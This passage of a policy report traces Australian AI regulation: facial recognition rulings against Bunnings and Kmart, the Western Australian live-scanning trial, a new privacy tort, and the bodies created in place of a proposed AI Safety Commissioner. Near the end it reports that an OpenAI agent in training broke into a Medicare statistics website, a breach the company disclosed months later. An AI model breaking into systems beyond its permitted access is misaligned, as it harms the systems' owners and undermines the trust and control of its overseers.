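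On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the main part of that ruling (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). The tribunal held that Bunnings could collect the faces without consent under the "permitted general situation" exception, which covers purposes such as acting on suspected serious misconduct. It agreed with Kind that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly. The OAIC stressed the tribunal's finding that Bunnings should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

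Kind had made a similar ruling against the discount chain Kmart in September 2025. Kmart had scanned everyone who entered 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch refund fraud. It is uncertain whether that ruling would stand under the tribunal's reasoning on Bunnings, since refund fraud is a less serious threat than violence against staff.

Nearly all of the people these shops scanned were not on any list, and the shops made no decision about them. Even for those on a list, being turned away from a hardware store might not count as an effect similar to a legal one. Recommendation 20 would therefore have stopped Bunnings only if a government had interpreted high risk to human rights broadly. The Privacy Act applies even when nobody makes a decision, because it regulates the collection of facial data. But under the tribunal's ruling, a shop with a crime problem, proper signs and a good risk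 assessment may be able to scan every customer.

### Live scanning in Western Australia

Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* notes that all Australian police forces use facial recognition on footage after the event, although in February 2025 the New South Wales force gave up a tool that still relied on a racially biased algorithm from 2011. In June 2026 police in Western Australia began scanning crowds live, which Electronic Frontiers Australia's *WA Police facial recognition* (2026) called an Australian first.

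The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports the results of a five-month trial in which cameras on or near marked police vehicles scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations. The scans produced 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. Police arrested 122 people, and also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders. The system immediately deleted the faces of people who were not on the alert list. No one was arrested because of a false alert, the police commissioner said in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), though each false alert led to an encounter with an officer.

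Police put the error rate at 0.00065%, which is 9 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this calculation. The rate is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely a false alert is. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that were false, which was 9 out of 292, or 3.1%. Neither figure covers wanted people who walked past without an alert.

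Both rates are far better than those of the London trials in 2018 and 2019. They also make a common argument against live scanning outdated. At the rate measured in Western Australia, scanning a crowd of 100,000 would produce less than one false alarm. Electronic Frontiers Australia warned of 100 false alarms in a crowd that size, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as IT Brief Australia reported.

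The surveillance argument for a moratorium has grown stronger over the same period. Police scanned about 4,700 people for every alert. At the Perth Royal Show, they scanned 223,749 people for 15 alerts and three arrests, or about 15,000 people per alert. Whether scanning so many people is proportionate is a question of values, which better software cannot settle. The Commission wanted parliaments to decide it.

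Western Australian police ran the trial under their existing powers and their own procedures. The final report describes a 2020 case that shows why that may not be enough. The campaigner Edward Bridges challenged police in South Wales, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that their live scanning was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. In Western Australia, a superintendent or more senior officer has to approve each deployment and consider both points. But one category on the alert list is people who "may pose a risk to themselves or others", which leaves a lot to officers' judgement. Without a national human rights act, a Perth resident would also find it hard to bring a case like Bridges's.

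Consultation fell well short of what Recommendation 19 asked for. McConvey (2026) reports in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* that the state's privacy commissioner was not consulted on the trial. Burt (2026) reports in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* that Aboriginal advocates and the privacy watchdog called the consultation that did take place rushed and inadequate. The police are now evaluating the trial themselves.

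### A right to sue for serious invasions of privacy

In Recommendation 21, the Commission asked the Australian Government to let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. It expected this to discourage intrusive, large-scale surveillance, whether or not the surveillance led to a decision. Opponents feared more litigation, less innovation and harm to press freedom.

Parliament created the right in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, the same Act that requires disclosure of automated decisions. The right took effect on 10 June 2025. A person can sue someone who intrudes on their seclusion, for example by watching their private activities, or who misuses information about them. The person suing must show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless, and that the public interest in their privacy outweighs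 any competing public interest.

The right to sue for invasion of privacy is the only one of the three recommendations that became law, but the idea was much older than the Australian Human Rights Commission's report. Law reform bodies in New South Wales and Victoria had recommended it in 2009 and 2010, and the Australian Law Reform Commission did so in detail in 2014. The competition regulator supported it in 2019. The wording of the Act also suggests that it drew on the older work, because its two grounds, intrusion and misuse of information, are the ones the Australian Law Reform Commission had proposed. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a broader right that was not limited to those grounds and also covered negligence.

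The new right is a poor defence against facial recognition in a crowd. Someone has to learn that a camera scanned them, persuade a court that a brief scan in a public place was serious, and pay for the case. The Act also exempts law enforcement bodies when they reasonably believe an invasion of privacy is necessary for their enforcement work, so it would probably not have helped anyone police scanned in Perth.

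## The AI Safety Commissioner and the bodies created instead

The OAIC told the Australian Human Rights Commission's inquiry that regulators would need technical expertise as AI use spread, and that a central body could supply it. The Commission proposed such a body, the AI Safety Commissioner, in Recommendations 22 and 23.

### An office to help regulators

Recommendation 22 gives the office four jobs:

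- build up existing regulators' technical knowledge of AI
- monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where human rights are at risk
- give policy makers independent expertise on AI and human rights
- issue guidance to government and companies on the law and ethics of using AI

The AI Safety Commissioner would be an independent statutory office, created by an Act of Parliament and legally independent of ministers. Under Recommendation 23, the Australian Government would pay for all or most of it. The office would have to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people, and would convene an advisory council. The Commission suggested ten possible members, including the competition regulator, the Chief Scientist and the national statistician. All ten were public bodies or officials. The Commission meant the list only as examples, but it is a strange one given that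 many submissions hoped the office would give civil society a say in AI policy.

Training regulators was the most important of the four jobs, and the Commission used bank lending to explain why. Banks have always judged whether applicants are likely to repay a loan, but they increasingly use AI to do it. The rules on lending still apply, but the people who enforce them may not know how to check a model. Suppose a bank's model has learned from past loans to give low scores to people from certain suburbs, where most people belong to one ethnic group. A regulator who reads only the bank's written lending policy will miss this, while a trained one would ask what data the bank used and compare refusal rates between groups.

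The same example shows why the Commission did not want the office to regulate AI itself. AI is a cluster of technologies with almost unlimited uses, and a single AI regulator would have to learn lending, medicine, policing and many other fields from scratch. The Commission thought it more effective for each use to be regulated by people who already know the field. Submissions generally agreed that no single body should regulate every use of AI.

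This argument is convincing only where there is a good law to enforce, because training does little without one. The Commission expected Parliament to fill the gaps by passing its other recommendations, such as notice of AI-informed decisions and a law on facial recognition, but Parliament has passed very few of them. If a government had created the AI Safety Commissioner and ignored the rest of the report, the office would have spent much of its time helping regulators apply laws that the Commission considered inadequate.

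"Safety" in the office's title meant protecting people from everyday harms caused by decisions, such as a false debt or an unfair refusal of credit. In later policy the word has often referred to the dangers of "frontier" models, the most advanced AI systems, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or act in ways their developers did not intend. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, made a similar distinction in July 2026 between everyday harms and frontier risks that could create entirely new kinds of harm.

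### Disputes over its purpose, powers and location

Some participants at a 2019 symposium wanted the new body to promote innovation as well as human rights. The Allens Hub, a university centre for technology law, and others saw a tension between the two aims. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted the body to focus on all human rights, not only privacy. The accounting firm KPMG also favoured a focus on rights, but saw nothing unusual in one public body pursuing both aims.

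The Australian Human Rights Commission decided that the office should not promote the economic benefits of AI. It argued that many companies already had a commercial reason to do that, while far fewer bodies worked to protect human rights. It added that regulation that upholds rights would encourage investment by making the rules more stable. The first reason is stronger because it holds even if protecting rights sometimes slows innovation. The second is plausible, but the Commission offered little evidence for it.

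Enforcement was more contentious. The NSW Bar Association suggested that a statutory office should possibly have enforcement powers. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted it to audit systems for bias and be able to fine their owners or ban a system. The Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies including Google and Facebook, warned against a new AI regulator, arguing that most problems with AI arise from how a particular sector uses it. It also opposed close monitoring of algorithms, saying that this could lead to commercial secrets being published and so discourage companies from investing in Australia.

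The Commission proposed a middle position, in which the office would have no power to fine or ban but could investigate or audit AI systems "in some circumstances" to find and reduce harm to human rights. It would use this power sparingly. Britain's privacy regulator already had a similar power. This seems a fair answer to the worry about secrets, because an auditor can inspect a system without publishing how it works. But Recommendation 22 is vaguer than the chapter around it. It mentions investigating "developments and trends", which a government could do by reading published research, without inspecting any company's system.

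The last dispute was over where to put the office. The Commonwealth Bank was among those who suggested placing it in an existing body, such as the Commission itself, the OAIC or the competition regulator. Others mainly wanted to avoid duplicating what regulators already did. The Commission described two models that had worked:

- The eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harm, has a separate office under its own Act. In 2021 the communications regulator employed all of the office's staff except the Commissioner.
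- The National Children's Commissioner is part of the Australian Human Rights Commission and can draw on its expertise in other areas of human rights.

The Commission said it was "agnostic" between the two models and asked the Attorney-General's Department to consult on the choice. This was sensible, since the Commission was itself a candidate to host the office. Either model would have kept the office out of a minister's department.

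### From mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

No government has created the office. In 2023 the industry department consulted on "safe and responsible AI", and the Commission again asked for an AI Safety Commissioner. The government gave its interim response in January 2024. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the industry minister, Ed Husic, said the government was considering mandatory guardrails, or binding duties for people who develop or use AI in high-risk settings. These could include testing products before and after release, disclosing the data behind them, and training staff. Husic also promised a voluntary safety standard and an expert group to advise on the guardrails, but did not mention a commissioner.

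The Human Technology Institute (HTI), where Santow then worked, welcomed the interim response as recognition that existing laws were inadequate. Its submission had called for an "AI Commissioner" to give independent expert advice to government and regulators, and guidance on law and ethics to industry and civil society. These roles are close to the third and fourth functions in Recommendation 22. HTI's proposal probably came directly from the 2021 one, because Santow had a part in both, although HTI's statement does not cite the earlier proposal.

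The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) published a proposals paper on the guardrails in September 2024 and gave the public four weeks to respond. The think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for an "AI Commissioner" to regulate AI across the whole economy under a new AI Act. This role was very different from the AI Safety Commissioner the Commission had proposed, and was the single AI regulator it had argued against.

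Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister in May 2025, and the government later dropped the proposed guardrails "with almost no explanation", according to the legal researcher Fraser (2026) in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*. The proposal had taken two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. The government also spent 15 months and $200,000 setting up an expert body to advise it on AI, then scrapped that too in February 2026.

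The Australian Government released the National AI Plan in place of the guardrails on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The government said that existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. Fraser points out that the government's own consultation had found those laws inadequate, and that the plan did not acknowledge the contradiction.

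Like the Commission's design, the plan leaves most enforcement to existing regulators. But the Commission also wanted new laws for those regulators to enforce and an independent office to help them. The government put off most of the new laws and set up a body of its own to help the regulators.

### The AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. They said it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support action on risks. Microsoft and the unions were among those who welcomed it. Dudley-Nicholson (2025), in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, reported that the institute would make sure companies complied with the law, but the Australian Government stated in its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee on AI that the institute "will not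 be a regulator".

| | AI Safety Commissioner (proposed) | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An Act of Parliament | No Act of its own; part of the industry department |
| Independence | Independent of government in structure, operations and mandate | Works within the department |
| Functions | Train regulators, monitor the use of AI, advise policy makers, issue guidance | Monitor and test frontier models, share findings with ministers and regulators, work with an international network |
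| Powers | Limited power to investigate or audit | No enforcement or audit powers announced |
| Human rights mandate | Its primary focus | Not in its stated role |
| Budget | "Adequately resourced", with no figure | $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year |

The main similarity between the two bodies is that both would help regulators keep up with AI without regulating it themselves, but they would look for different problems. An AI Safety Commissioner with the power to audit government systems might have caught robodebt's income averaging, whereas tests of frontier models would not have.

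The last of the Commission's four jobs, writing guidance, has largely gone to the National AI Centre, which published its *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025. The centre's purpose is to help industry benefit economically from AI, so the main source of advice on using AI responsibly also promotes AI. The Commission had wanted to keep these roles separate.

ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, started as the institute's first general manager in May 2026. ASPI's *S. Kate Conroy* lists earlier jobs as chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems and as AI safety adviser to the Queensland Government. Conroy also remains the air force's lead on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*. This experience is relevant to evaluating AI systems, but a general manager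 in a department lacks the legal protection that would allow a statutory commissioner to publish findings that embarrassed the government.

The newsletter *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* described the institute as having "no real powers" and a fairly modest budget. Fraser similarly argued that testing advanced AI is too expensive for the institute to do everything the government expected of it. The budget, which averages about $7.5 million a year, might have achieved more in the office the Commission proposed, since training regulators and writing guidance cost much less than testing frontier models. Working inside government also has advantages. The department could set up the institute without waiting for Parliament, and the institute's staff may find it easier to get ministers' attention. These advantages matter more for urgent technical advice than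 for checking how the government itself uses AI.

The institute does not seem to have originated in the 2021 report. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), the independent senator asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre and quoted evidence from Greg Sadler of the Good Ancestors Project. Sadler wanted an institute "on the UK model" that would study the risks of next-generation models. He also thought that the National AI Centre's work on adoption competed with safety. The Commission gave much the same reason for keeping its proposed office out of promoting innovation.

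Neither Husic's 2024 announcement nor the government's 2026 reply to the Senate committee mentions the Commission's 2021 report. In the reply, the government does credit the Robodebt Royal Commission for the planned framework on automated decisions, so it was willing to name an inquiry whose recommendations it was following. The omission of the 2021 report is therefore some evidence that the report had little influence on the institute's creation.

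### The Office of AI and the July 2026 priorities

On 15 July 2026 the government set up another body, the Office of AI, inside the Prime Minister's department. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* (2026), its job is to coordinate agencies and to design and legislate a national AI standard. The early plans focused on large data centres' energy and water use and on copyright protection for Australian artists. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026) called the government's plan to legislate specifically for AI a significant change of policy.

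In Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, a release from the same day, Anthony Albanese promised a set of consumer safety priorities. Ayres, Leigh and Charlton were among the ministers who announced them on 20 July. Gadens (2026), a law firm, lists five:

- a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to assess and reduce risks before their products cause harm
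- a second round of privacy reform
- a review of consumer law, covering AI agents that buy things for people and "surveillance pricing", in which a shop uses personal data to estimate how much each customer will pay
- policy on AI safety at work
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

These priorities are much closer to what the Commission meant by safety than the institute's frontier testing is. But four different ministers lead them, and no independent body oversees all five. Fraser noted that most were old policies the government had neglected for months or years, and that it was unclear who would coordinate them. An AI Safety Commissioner could have told Parliament which ones had stalled, but could not have forced a minister to act.

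### The planned regulator for frontier AI

Later in 2026 an incident involving OpenAI changed the government's position on regulation. On 18 June an AI agent the company was training broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day. The company apologised for the breach and for its slow response. It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

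On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He also announced a new AI safety regulator, to be established by legislation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to let independent evaluators test their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The regulator could impose financial penalties, but the government has not yet said how large. The ACTU supported the plan in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*.

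The planned regulator would be able to punish some companies, whereas the AI Safety Commissioner proposed by the Commission would have had no power to punish anyone. The regulator's scope would be narrower, however, because its powers would apply to only a few companies and the duties announced so far are about security and dangerous model behaviour. The Commissioner would have covered almost any use of AI that put human rights at risk.

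The Commission's argument against an AI regulator is also weaker here than it was for bank lending. The Commission assumed that harm comes from using AI in a particular setting, which some existing regulator already understands. The OpenAI agent caused harm during training, before the company had sold it for any purpose, so no sector's regulator was an obvious choice to supervise it. There is a good case for a specialist regulator of frontier developers, but existing regulators would still need help with other cases, because a person unfairly refused a loan by a bank's model would still have to rely on the regulators the Commission wanted to train.

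In September the government had already proposed safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting, and rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reported on 25 November that the government had also released a draft digital duty of care bill. The government intends to legislate the AI standards in early 2027. The new regulator does not yet exist because it depends on that legislation.
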